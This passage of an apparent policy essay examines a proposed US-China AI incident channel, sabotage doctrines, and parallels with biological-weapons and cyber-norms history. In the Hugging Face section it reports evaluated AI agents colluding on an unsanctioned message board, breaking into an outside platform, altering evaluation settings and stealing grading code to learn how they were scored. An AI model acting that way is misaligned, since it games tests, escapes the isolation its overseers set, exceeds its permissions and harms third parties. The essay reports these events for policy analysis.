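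A warning is only useful if someone answers it, so staffing matters. Bessent leads for the United States, but a finance ministry is an unusual choice to run a 24-hour desk for reports of escaped AI software. Wang writes that China has not said which office will take the calls. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to talk regularly before an emergency. China has often ignored American calls in past crises, so routine test messages would be a sensible start.

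Some incidents could fall under either the channel or the planned memorandum on military crisis communications. The merchant ship that American forces nearly boarded because of a chatbot's error was Chinese, according to Wang's retelling of the CNN report. Aircraft had taken off when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's work and stopped the operation. No AI had escaped and nobody was hurt, so an American official might well decide there was nothing to report, but a Chinese official might think the channel should cover exactly this kind of incident.

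Companies will usually know about an incident before their government does. Bessent told *The Axios Show*, in the interview that Brown reports, that the US government's reviews of AI models are voluntary and that "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility. So the US government may have nothing to share until a company chooses to report an incident. Its lawyers may prefer to wait, since a report can become evidence in court. California sued OpenAI in November over one of the summer's incidents.

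The words "its models" are also a problem for China because its leading developers let anyone download and modify many of their models. If a criminal in Brazil used an altered Chinese model to attack a hospital in Ohio, the developer and Beijing might not know about it. Bessent complains that people can import such models anywhere "without guardrails". A duty to report could reasonably cover models that a country's companies are running, but it could hardly cover every copy of a model they have released.

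### Accident or attack

A training run may fail because of a software bug, bad data, faulty chips or sabotage. Engineers don't always find the cause, and a competent saboteur would try to make the damage look like a bug. How strongly a government suspects sabotage depends partly on how common it thinks sabotage is.

Suppose, for illustration, that accidents cause 10 unexplained failures a year in a country's AI projects and sabotage causes one every ten years. Sabotage then causes 1 in 101 failures, or about 1 percent, and engineers can reasonably assume that any given failure was an accident. If the government comes to believe that sabotage causes 2.5 failures a year, it will put the share at 2.5 out of 12.5, or 20 percent.

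If each failure has a 20 percent chance of being an attack, a government can reasonably treat it as a possible attack. Suppose overlooking a real attack is ten times as bad as carrying out a security investigation. Investigating is then worthwhile once the chance of an attack passes 10 percent, which happens when the government believes there are about 1.1 acts of sabotage a year.

If a sabotage doctrine raised the government's estimate of sabotage from 0.1 to 2.5 while the true figure stayed at 0.1, investigators would spend nearly all their time looking for saboteurs who did not exist. A think-tank report probably couldn't shift the estimate of an intelligence service, which has better sources, that far. An official American doctrine might, because it would show that the United States had both the means and the permission to commit sabotage.

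A government that suspects sabotage also has good reasons not to report a failure. Someone who tampered with a training run remotely may not know whether it worked. Reporting the failure would confirm that it did, and a detailed report would show which defenses had been weak. But if the failure became public anyway, the government's silence would look like concealment. A false explanation can look even worse, as the Soviet Union found after blaming an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk on tainted meat.

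Suspicious incidents do not always lead to accusations. According to Brown, Bessent also told *The Axios Show* that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. Bessent said the incident helped Beijing realize how powerful the technology was, though a Chinese security official might easily have suspected an American operation. Bessent has an interest in making the talks look productive, but if he is right, an embarrassing failure made China more willing to discuss AI safety.

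### Why suspicion makes a warning more valuable

Defenders of the channel can reply that suspicion of an attack makes it more useful. A government that is sure it has suffered an accident learns little from a phone call, but a call could prevent a war if the government thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an attack and is considering retaliation.

Suppose American AI agents break into Chinese networks, and that Washington would promptly send a warning with details China could check after 90 percent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 30 percent of deliberate attacks. The second figure is lower because a false warning would lead investigators to the attacker's own agents, and they might discover it was false. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability using new evidence, China's suspicion would change as follows.

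| China's initial estimate that the break-in was deliberate | After a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 20% | 8% | 64% |

A warning lowers China's suspicion by 12 percentage points when China is already worried about sabotage, and by less than one point when it isn't. This supports the view that threats make the channel more useful. But threats also make silence more dangerous, because China would expect a call once a channel exists. It could then take a day's silence as a sign of guilt when Washington simply hadn't heard from the company, whereas it could not infer much from silence if there were no channel. A channel without a rule for how quickly companies must inform their government could therefore make some crises worse.

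The channel helps much less when a country's own AI project fails and it suspects a rival of sabotage. Its officials could ask the rival, but they would learn almost nothing from a denial, because a guilty government and an innocent one would both deny it. Critics of sabotage doctrines are therefore right about failures at home, but defenders of the channel are right about AI that escapes across a border, which is the case Bessent's description of the channel fits better.

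The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of both problems. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to report signs of interference with its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk. Either could request information about other unexplained nuclear incidents. A similar clause for AI would let a government ask about a suspicious failure before it retaliated. It might not believe the answer, but asking could give its engineers time to find a bug.

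Governments could also send the political message and the technical details separately. Officials could pass on a short warning, while computer emergency response teams, which UN members have agreed not to attack, exchange the data needed to stop an intrusion. The teams would need to know which machines the agents were using, but not where the developer had trained the agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

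The best test of these arguments is an incident from July 2026, two months before the channel existed. Agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from each other had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

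Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face, so Beijing had reason to care about the break-in. If the agents had attacked a similar platform in China, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, some using unreported software flaws, and might have traced them to an American company. Those are the usual signs of an intelligence operation. The investigators could not have seen the motive, and an American claim that the software was only trying to find out how a test was graded would have sounded like a poor excuse.

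A prompt warning could have told China that the agents belonged to OpenAI, that they had escaped from a test and that no American official had ordered an attack. It could also have listed the machines involved and the time OpenAI expected to shut the agents down. Chinese engineers could then have blocked those machines and watched whether the intrusion stopped on schedule. If it did, they would have had some evidence that the warning was honest.

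The warning could not have been complete, because OpenAI needed time to learn what had happened. By its account, on July 19 five agents used other agents' work to run commands on its research machines, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, November 2026). An early message might have understated the problem, and China might have taken a later correction for a lie. Officials would do better to send a warning marked as incomplete than to wait for a full account.

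A warning would also have shown Beijing that OpenAI's agents could find and use unknown software flaws. A government with a sabotage doctrine might treat that ability as grounds for sabotage. Chinese hackers could have used a list of the flaws until software companies fixed them. Washington could have reduced that risk by describing the intruders first and the flaws later.

However, Washington would have kept little secret by staying silent, because OpenAI publicly called the break-in a "warning shot" and METR described it in detail within weeks. Attacks with outside victims tend to become public, so an early warning often reveals only what the rival would soon read in the news. This strengthens the case for warning, at least for the United States. Chinese censors can keep an incident out of the news for longer, so Beijing would give up more secrecy by reporting one.

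### Safety research that rivals could share

Incident reports reveal particular failures, but safety research can be useful to both countries without doing so. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues judge possible joint projects by whether the work might advance dangerous AI abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They consider verification research and shared protocols (common procedures for developing and handling AI safely) the most suitable for cooperation.

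Research on verification needs only prototypes, not access to a rival's data centers. Protocols carry even less risk because they can be written for any developer. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to share, since a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain hazardous biological information.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even these, according to EconoTimes. On the Chinese side, a scholar quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter about AI safety in China, recommends technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety and talks on terminology and how to classify risks. Neither proposal includes access to models or data centers.

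Export rules could get in the way of sharing safety information. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China's commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list. The ministries say they want to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, and that normal international exchanges could continue. American officials also worry about losing control of AI. But a Chinese engineer who is unsure whether a testing method counts as controlled technology may say nothing at a meeting with Americans, whatever Beijing thinks about sabotage. Written exemptions for safety work in both countries' export rules would help.

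### Which standards survive a threat of sabotage

A government worried about sabotage should be willing to share a safety standard that reveals little about any particular project. Some parts of a common safety regime are therefore much easier to share than others.

| What governments might share | What a rival could learn | How far it can be shared under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Almost nothing about any project | Fully |
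| Test methods | Which dangers the other side can detect | Mostly, leaving out hazardous material |
| Risk thresholds | What the other side considers intolerable | Fully, but they may double as triggers for sabotage |
| Test results | Which models are strongest and where their safeguards fail | Mainly for models already released |
| Security practice | How developers protect models and buildings | Only as general advice |

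The two governments have not yet agreed on definitions, which are the easiest standards to share. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's official text of the agreement uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless while the American term covers all AI, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A future official could therefore argue that an ordinary chatbot's mistake was not a "super intelligence" incident and did not need to be reported.

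The agreement on military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit has a similar gap. AsiaOne quoted him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the broader rule but not the narrower one. The two countries could define "major" actions and the human involvement required without revealing anything about their weapons.

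Test methods are nearly as safe to share. If both countries used the same method to test whether a model can hack a power grid or hide its abilities from its developers, each could trust its own results more without having to show them to the other. A developer who knows the exact questions can train a model to pass, so the countries could publish the method and let each laboratory write its own questions.

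Risk thresholds define which results should delay a model's release or bring in the government, without revealing how close any company is to them. Under a sabotage doctrine, they could also become triggers for an attack. If Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as fully automated AI research, a government that wanted to attack at that point could use a definition its rival had helped to write. MAIM's supporters would welcome this, because clear limits make accidental conflict less likely. But a laboratory that reached the threshold would then have a strong reason to hide its results, even though the standard was meant to prompt caution. The two governments could lower this risk by stating that crossing a threshold calls for a pause and consultation and does not justify an attack.

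Test results are more sensitive because a saboteur could use them to identify the most important project. But China would lose little by discussing American researchers' findings about its open models, which anyone can already download and test. Bessent thinks Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", which suggests they might learn something from the discussion. They might also suspect a commercial motive, since he argues that American companies must keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both countries could make the exchange more credible by using a jointly designed test and publishing the results for American models too.

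Security practice is the hardest to share. Both governments want to stop terrorists from stealing a powerful model, and both could publish general advice, such as limiting how many employees can copy the model. But details about a particular laboratory's security would help a foreign intelligence service break in. Even general advice conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want states to remain able to disrupt each other's projects. A government that relied on that ability would have little reason to help its rival's laboratories keep intruders out.

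## What the history of biological arms control shows

In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries promised never to develop or keep biological weapons, but neither superpower could check whether the other complied. The United States had already publicly given up its own weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty while secretly building what became by far the world's largest biological weapons program. Mazarr proposes a public pledge not to attack Chinese AI. Anyone who expects such a promise to reassure Beijing has to explain why the clearer American gesture of giving up biological weapons failed to reassure Moscow.

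### The American renunciation

On November 25, 1969, the United States renounced all biological weapons, including those meant to sicken people rather than kill them. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, President Nixon (1969) warned that germ warfare could start global epidemics. He limited future research to defense and endorsed a British proposal for a treaty.

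The secret written order was less restrictive. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which the State Department's Office of the Historian later published, Henry Kissinger allowed research into "offensive aspects" of germs where defense required it. This was reasonable, because nobody can prepare for a weapon without studying how it might work. But it meant that a Soviet scientist who saw an American experiment could not always tell whether it was for attack or defense.

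The United States did give up its biological weapons. American and foreign reporters watched it dispose of them, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The country lost fairly little military strength by disarming, because its planners saw little military use for biological weapons and it kept its nuclear and chemical weapons.

A treaty followed quickly. In March 1971 Moscow stopped insisting that any ban also cover chemical weapons, and that August the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts. Leitenberg explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that, to agree on these drafts, their negotiators had removed the British text's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. Nicholas Sims, writing for the Acronym Institute, thinks other governments may have been so grateful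 for the Soviet concession that they did not press for a stronger treaty.

The UN General Assembly approved the text of the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to the legal scholar Tuzmukhamedov. The convention took effect in March 1975 as the first agreement to ban an entire class of weapons. Its members had to police each other. A government that suspected a violation could ask the other government about it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

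### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. According to Leitenberg, no other country had such a program at the time. At the end of 1971, as the UN was approving the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee authorized a huge expansion that would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and harder to treat.

The new program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war with the United States seemed likely. Much of the work happened at Biopreparat, an organization that posed as part of the civilian biotechnology industry. The disguise was convincing because factories that grow bacteria for medicine and for weapons use much of the same equipment.

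The Soviet records of the decision remain classified, so historians rely mainly on interviews with scientists who worked in the program. Zilinskas draws on these interviews to identify six factors behind the decision, and most have little to do with anything Americans said. Officials in the old program wanted to keep it going. The armed forces liked to copy new Western technology and believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. They also worried about a war with China, whose population was far larger.

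Soviet biologists had their own motive for expanding the weapons program. For decades Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly complained that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person behind the expansion.

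### Why Moscow doubted the renunciation

In August 1972, the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers. He complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. The KGB told scientists in secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that they therefore had to do the same. Soviet officials suspected that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies.

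Some of this suspicion was probably sincere. Soviet leaders assumed that Americans would cheat because they would have done so themselves, according to Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). But Soviet military intelligence also routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals obtain money for new weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence agencies knew that the United States had disarmed but may not have told anyone below them.

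An American article may have made matters worse. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college published "Ethnic Weapons", in which a doctor speculated about agents that would harm only certain populations. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea. Zilinskas is sure that it reached Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet program, and that Smirnov would have used such evidence against colleagues who wanted to abandon biological weapons.

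Zilinskas infers this from Soviet habits, not from a document. If the inference is right, the article is a close precedent for the CNAS report on AGI, because a government that controls its own press may have mistaken one author's speculation for American policy. Chinese media have been more discerning so far, since even Guancha told its readers that the CNAS report was not official policy. Smirnov wanted a bigger program anyway, and would presumably have found another argument for it without the doctor's article.

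### The FBI's deception

Meanwhile, some American officials were secretly telling Moscow that Nixon's promise was false. The FBI and the Army had already been deceiving Soviet intelligence about American weapons research. In 1959 the FBI offered an Army sergeant named Cassidy to a Soviet naval attaché as a supposed spy. He worked as a double agent for two decades and gave the Soviets false information that exaggerated the American chemical weapons program, according to Lobster's *Cold War Stories*.

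The deception also covered biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The CIA and the National Security Council did not learn of it until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The historian and former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff made the biological part of the deception more widely known in *Polyakov's Run* (2000).

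Historians disagree about how much harm the FBI and Army's deception operation did. According to Lobster, Garthoff told a conference at Princeton that it may have led the Soviet Union to make deadlier chemical and biological agents. In their history of the Soviet program, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" but say only that it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

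The timing is suspicious, because the false messages arrived while Soviet leaders were deciding whether to expand the program. The best available documents do not show whether the deception changed that decision. Researchers obtained Central Committee papers on the program in 2006 and found no mention of the deception, but the papers date from 1986 to 1992. Proving an effect would require records from 1969 to 1971.

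The deception probably mattered most, if it mattered at all, in arguments among Soviet officials. Some in the defense ministry thought biological weapons were ineffective and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. They could have pointed to Nixon's decision as evidence that the Americans agreed. A trusted spy's report that the decision was a trick would have made that argument much harder to win. But Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were powerful advocates with other reasons for wanting the program, so it might well have gone ahead without the FBI's deception.

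The false Soviet belief that the United States had a secret biological weapons program was hard to correct. By Leitenberg's account, Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American program between 1971 and 1992. The Soviet program continued anyway. A suspicious government can always take a failed search as proof that its rival is good at hiding things.

An American pledge not to sabotage Chinese AI would face the same difficulty. Nixon could at least destroy weapons in front of reporters, which nobody can do with a covert plan. The White House would also have to ensure that every American agency kept the pledge, including those that specialize in deceiving foreign intelligence services. In 1970, the White House did not know that two of them were undermining its policy.

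### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. The military, which had a microbiology facility there known as Compound 19, did not tell even the local health officials what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that the officials might have saved more people if they had known.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which directed much of the public's attention to the wrong danger. Posters warned residents about uninspected meat, and officials stopped vehicles entering the city from the south and burned any such meat they found. The response still had some value, because medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' families and clinics vaccinated tens of thousands of people.

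Reports of the epidemic reached the Western press in early 1980. That March, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation under the Convention's provision for consultations between members. Moscow repeated the story about meat. The United States had no right to inspect anything, so it could do little except say that it did not believe the answer.

In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the story in the United States, attributing 96 cases, 64 of them fatal, to infected animals and meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues who attended found it plausible but wanted more evidence. Meselson kept asking to visit, and in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he and his colleagues began their own investigation in the city.

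Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the epidemic from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government used to pay compensation. They worked out where 66 of the patients, including some survivors, had probably been when they were infected. Sixty of these locations were in a strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

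Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction for most of the day on April 2, but rarely did so during the rest of the month. Five army reservists who later caught anthrax had also started classes on April 2 at a base next to the compound. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from the compound that day. The total released could have been as little as a few milligrams, and was probably less than a gram.

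Meselson and colleagues documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The government's list had 68 names, but preserved tissue from three of those people did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and the list omitted one unidentified victim. The researchers could not determine what the military had been doing with the anthrax or how it got out.

Soviet documents show why the government kept lying for so long. In January 1990, the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information about it with the Americans. According to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict Moscow's claims that it had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day.

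By then, admitting to a single accident would have exposed an entire illegal program. This is the strongest historical reason to doubt that a government would use an AI incident channel to report a failure in a secret military project, especially one it had promised not to have.

In May 1992, newspapers quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time. He also acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program in violation of the Convention. But the head of his own disarmament committee soon questioned the military explanation for the outbreak, and since 1999 Russian officials have maintained that all Soviet research was defensive.

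### How the visits of the 1990s broke down

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet program only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close the program. Gorbachev denied that it existed. Moscow allowed the first Western visits in January 1991, but the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived.

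In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on a wider exchange in which Russia would open its military biological facilities and Russian experts could visit American and British sites. UnHerd (2022), a British online magazine, recounts that the Russians asked to see two plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. The request had some basis, since the Soviet Union had hidden weapons work behind a civilian industry and Soviet officials had long accused the Americans of doing the same. But Pfizer had signed no treaty, and it was furious about having foreign inspectors near its trade secrets.

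Reciprocity was only part of the problem. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators, who ran the discussions about access to military sites "into the ground" between 1993 and 1996, and Yeltsin, who lost interest. Three of the main military laboratories have never opened to foreign visitors. Visitors got much better access to Biopreparat and to facilities under the agriculture ministry, where the United States and the European Union were paying to convert the buildings to civilian research, and could eventually confirm that the work there had become legitimate. These institutes needed foreign money, which gave them a reason to let foreigners in that the military lacked.

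An AI agreement would also depend on companies. Private American firms own most of the data centers and laboratories that Chinese inspectors would want to see, and inspectors could learn a lot of commercially valuable information there. American officials would need the firms' cooperation before they could offer Beijing anything in return for access to Chinese sites.

### The rejection of 2001

Members of the Convention had meanwhile tried to fix its central weakness. In September 1994 they gave negotiators a mandate to strengthen the treaty, according to Dando and Whitby (2025), who took part in those efforts as members of civil society. The revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programs had increased support for doing so. By 2001 the negotiators had drafted a protocol, a supplementary agreement under which countries would declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them.

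The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat, because a small weapons project can hide inside a legal laboratory. They also said that inspections could expose American biodefense work and companies' secrets. Both objections had some force. Together they made for a difficult transparency-security trade-off, because inspections might have revealed too much about honest countries while still failing to expose cheats. Ward (2004) thinks the effort was in trouble from the start because the 1994 mandate was "badly flawed".

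The Pfizer visits also contributed to the rejection. David Kelly, the weapons expert who led the Western delegation to Russia, called the "intensely negative reaction" of Pfizer and later of the American drug industry "a contributory factor". The attempt to inspect a suspected violator therefore made it harder to create a universal inspection system.

### The Convention in 2026

The members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention, which still has no inspectors more than half a century after it opened for signature. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics. Its eighth session, in February 2026, made modest progress and ended with a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). The ninth ended the same way on August 21, and officials circulated a seventh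 revision of the group's draft final report the following week, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) lists the tenth and last planned session for December 7 to 11.

One proposal before the group resembles Mazarr's pledge for AI. Iran, whose nuclear sites had by then been bombed in two wars, submitted a paper for the August session on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. An obvious objection to such a ban is that the countries most likely to attack a laboratory are those that doubt it is peaceful. A promise to spare civilian data centers would face the same objection.

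The Convention has had some success despite its weaknesses. CBW Events (2026) points out that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many people had feared, and gives the Convention much of the credit. But it is hard to know how many countries would have built them without a treaty, because germs are unreliable weapons that can infect the attacker's own population.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

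Biology and AI are both dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and equipment serve peaceful and military purposes. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention was much easier to agree on than any limit on advanced AI would be today.

| | Biological weapons around 1972 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Strong, with a ban on use in war dating from 1925 | None against building it |
| Official restraint | The United States had renounced the weapons | Neither country has renounced advanced AI or sabotage of the other's |
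| Cost of giving it up | Low, in the American view | Very high for both countries |
| Peaceful uses | Medicine, vaccines and farming | Almost every industry |
| What is easy to hide | Small laboratories and stored germs | Models and algorithms, but not the largest data centers |

Most of these differences make agreement on AI harder. The last one makes it easier, because satellites could not show what was growing inside a Soviet vaccine plant.

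This history gives critics of sabotage doctrines some support. Nixon's public restraint helped make a global norm possible. Other governments would probably have been less willing to accept a ban if the United States had kept its own germ weapons while warning the Soviet Union not to build any. The "Ethnic Weapons" article and the FBI's deception also suggest that hints of hostile intent can help hard-liners in a rival government, although nobody has shown that either one changed a Soviet decision.

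MAIM's supporters can reply that the norm did not stop the Soviet Union from breaking its promise for almost twenty years. This fits Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a state has little reason to trust a pledge it can neither check nor enforce. But a threat of sabotage would not have solved the problem either. Although Western governments suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk, they did not know how large the program was or where most of it took place until Pasechnik told them, so they would not have known what to sabotage.

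The norm still constrained the Soviet Union in one way while it was cheating, because Soviet leaders could not deter anyone with biological weapons they could not admit to having. A government that secretly broke an AI agreement would not have that problem, since a powerful model can do valuable research for its owner even if no one else knows it exists.

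## What the history of cyber norms shows

Cyber norms are the closest parallel to AI, because governments negotiated them while practicing sabotage and, in the American case, publicly defending it. The United States and China have agreed several times at the United Nations on how states should behave online. In 2018 the US military announced that it would disrupt hackers on foreign networks. Governments have less reason to hide such sabotage than Soviet leaders had to hide their biological weapons, because a treaty banned those weapons and no treaty bans computer sabotage in general.

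### Stuxnet

In June 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It had apparently also spread to more than 60,000 computers, over half of them in Iran and others in countries such as India, Indonesia and China. Press reports in 2012 attributed it to the United States and Israel. According to The National Interest's *Stuxnet and the Dangers of Cyberwar*, President Obama worried that others would cite the attack to justify their own, but decided that delaying Iran's nuclear program was worth the risk. His advisers thought it was too early to work out general principles for using cyber weapons.

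Stuxnet resembles the sabotage MAIM's supporters have in mind, since a state covertly damaged a rival's most sensitive technology in peacetime to slow its progress. But nobody announced the policy beforehand, so the operation could delay Iran's nuclear program but could not deter Iran.

Experts disagree about how much Stuxnet changed. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA and the CIA, said "somebody has crossed the Rubicon" and, with some reservations, compared the moment to August 1945. His remark inspired the subtitle of a book described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*. According to *Stuxnet* (2018), an analysis of the worm's effects, the worm made governments realize that their own critical infrastructure was vulnerable. The analysis recommends confidence-building measures. Myriam Dunn Cavelty, writing in a 2014 collection from the Israeli institute INSS,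 instead sees "much persistence and little change" in the debate about cyber threats.

The history of the UN talks fits Dunn Cavelty's view better. Russia raised the subject at the UN in 1998. A group of government experts agreed on the first consensus report in July 2010, weeks after researchers found Stuxnet, and another group agreed on the next in June 2013, a year after the press reported who was behind it. The exposure of this major act of sabotage did not stop the talks, but there is little sign that it drove them.

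Stuxnet made American diplomats easier to accuse of hypocrisy. The Obama administration had been promoting "norms of responsible behavior" before the press revealed its part in the cyberattack. Beijing made the accusation forcefully after Edward Snowden leaked evidence of widespread American spying in 2013, as Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat*.

### The eleven norms

Governments that will not sign a cyber treaty may still accept a norm. Hollis and Finnemore (2017), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, call norms the "policy tool of choice" for cybersecurity. The main set comes from the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015), whose twenty members, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on eleven "voluntary, non-binding" norms. The table paraphrases them.

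| Norm | What a state should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to keep computer networks stable and secure |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| (c) | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for unlawful cyber acts against other states |
| (d) | Help other states prosecute criminal and terrorist uses of networks |
| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy |
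| (f) | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or disrupt its services to the public |
| (g) | Protect its own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure |
| (i) | Keep supply chains trustworthy and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
| (j) | Encourage people to report software flaws, and share the remedies |
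| (k) | Not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use its own teams for attacks |

Norm (f) comes closest to prohibiting sabotage, but its full text covers only acts that violate a state's obligations under international law. A government that considers its attack self-defense, as MAIM's supporters would, could argue that the norm does not apply. The United Nations working group confirmed in a 2021 report that norms do not prohibit otherwise lawful actions.

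It is also unclear whether norm (f) protects AI. Each government decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so China could designate its AI data centers. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) opposes any cyber sabotage of critical infrastructure. Its examples include energy, finance and "defense science, technology and industry". The last might cover some AI laboratories, but none of the examples explicitly refers to them.

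Norm (i) may be more useful for AI. ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021) words the norm to mean that states should seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". China's suspicion of Nvidia's H20 chip and American fears of poisoned models both concern hidden functions, so the two governments have already agreed on language they can use to discuss both.

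### Agreement before and after "defend forward"

In December 2015 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus that states should be guided by the experts' report. Agreement then broke down, and states reached it again only after Washington adopted a more aggressive policy.

| Date | Sabotage and doctrine | UN talks |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2010 | Researchers discover Stuxnet | Experts reach their first consensus report |
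| July 2015 | | Experts agree on the eleven norms |
| June 2017 | | The next expert group fails to agree |
| September 2018 | The Pentagon announces "defend forward" | |
| December 2018 | | The General Assembly creates two new groups |
| March and May 2021 | | Both groups adopt consensus reports |
| July 2025 | | Members agree on a permanent forum |
| March 2026 | The White House publishes its cyber strategy | The forum's first session ends without an agenda |
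| July 2026 | | The forum adopts an agenda |

The 2017 round failed mainly over international law. The United States and its allies wanted the report to spell out how the laws of war and the right of self-defense apply to cyberattacks. Cuba objected publicly that this would legitimize military action in cyberspace, and Russia and China reportedly had similar concerns. The dispute was still going in July 2026, when Switzerland, speaking for 33 countries, regretted that the latest UN report had left out explicit language on the laws of war and insisted that applying those laws online would not make conflict more likely.

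This is a bad sign for one part of MAIM, whose supporters want rivals to agree on what would justify sabotage. A government that expects to be the target may see such an agreement as permission for others to attack it. China might find it easier to sign a general promise of restraint than a list of circumstances in which the United States may disable Chinese data centers.

"Defend forward" was the Pentagon's policy of confronting hackers before they reached American networks. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy, which Segal and Laskai quote, committed American operators to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict. Cyber Command carried out the policy through "persistent engagement", a campaign against hackers' infrastructure.

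Three months later the General Assembly created a working group open to every UN member and a new group of 25 experts. The working group adopted its report in March 2021. In May, the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2021) reaffirmed the eleven norms and added guidance on how to apply them. The United States and China agreed to both reports.

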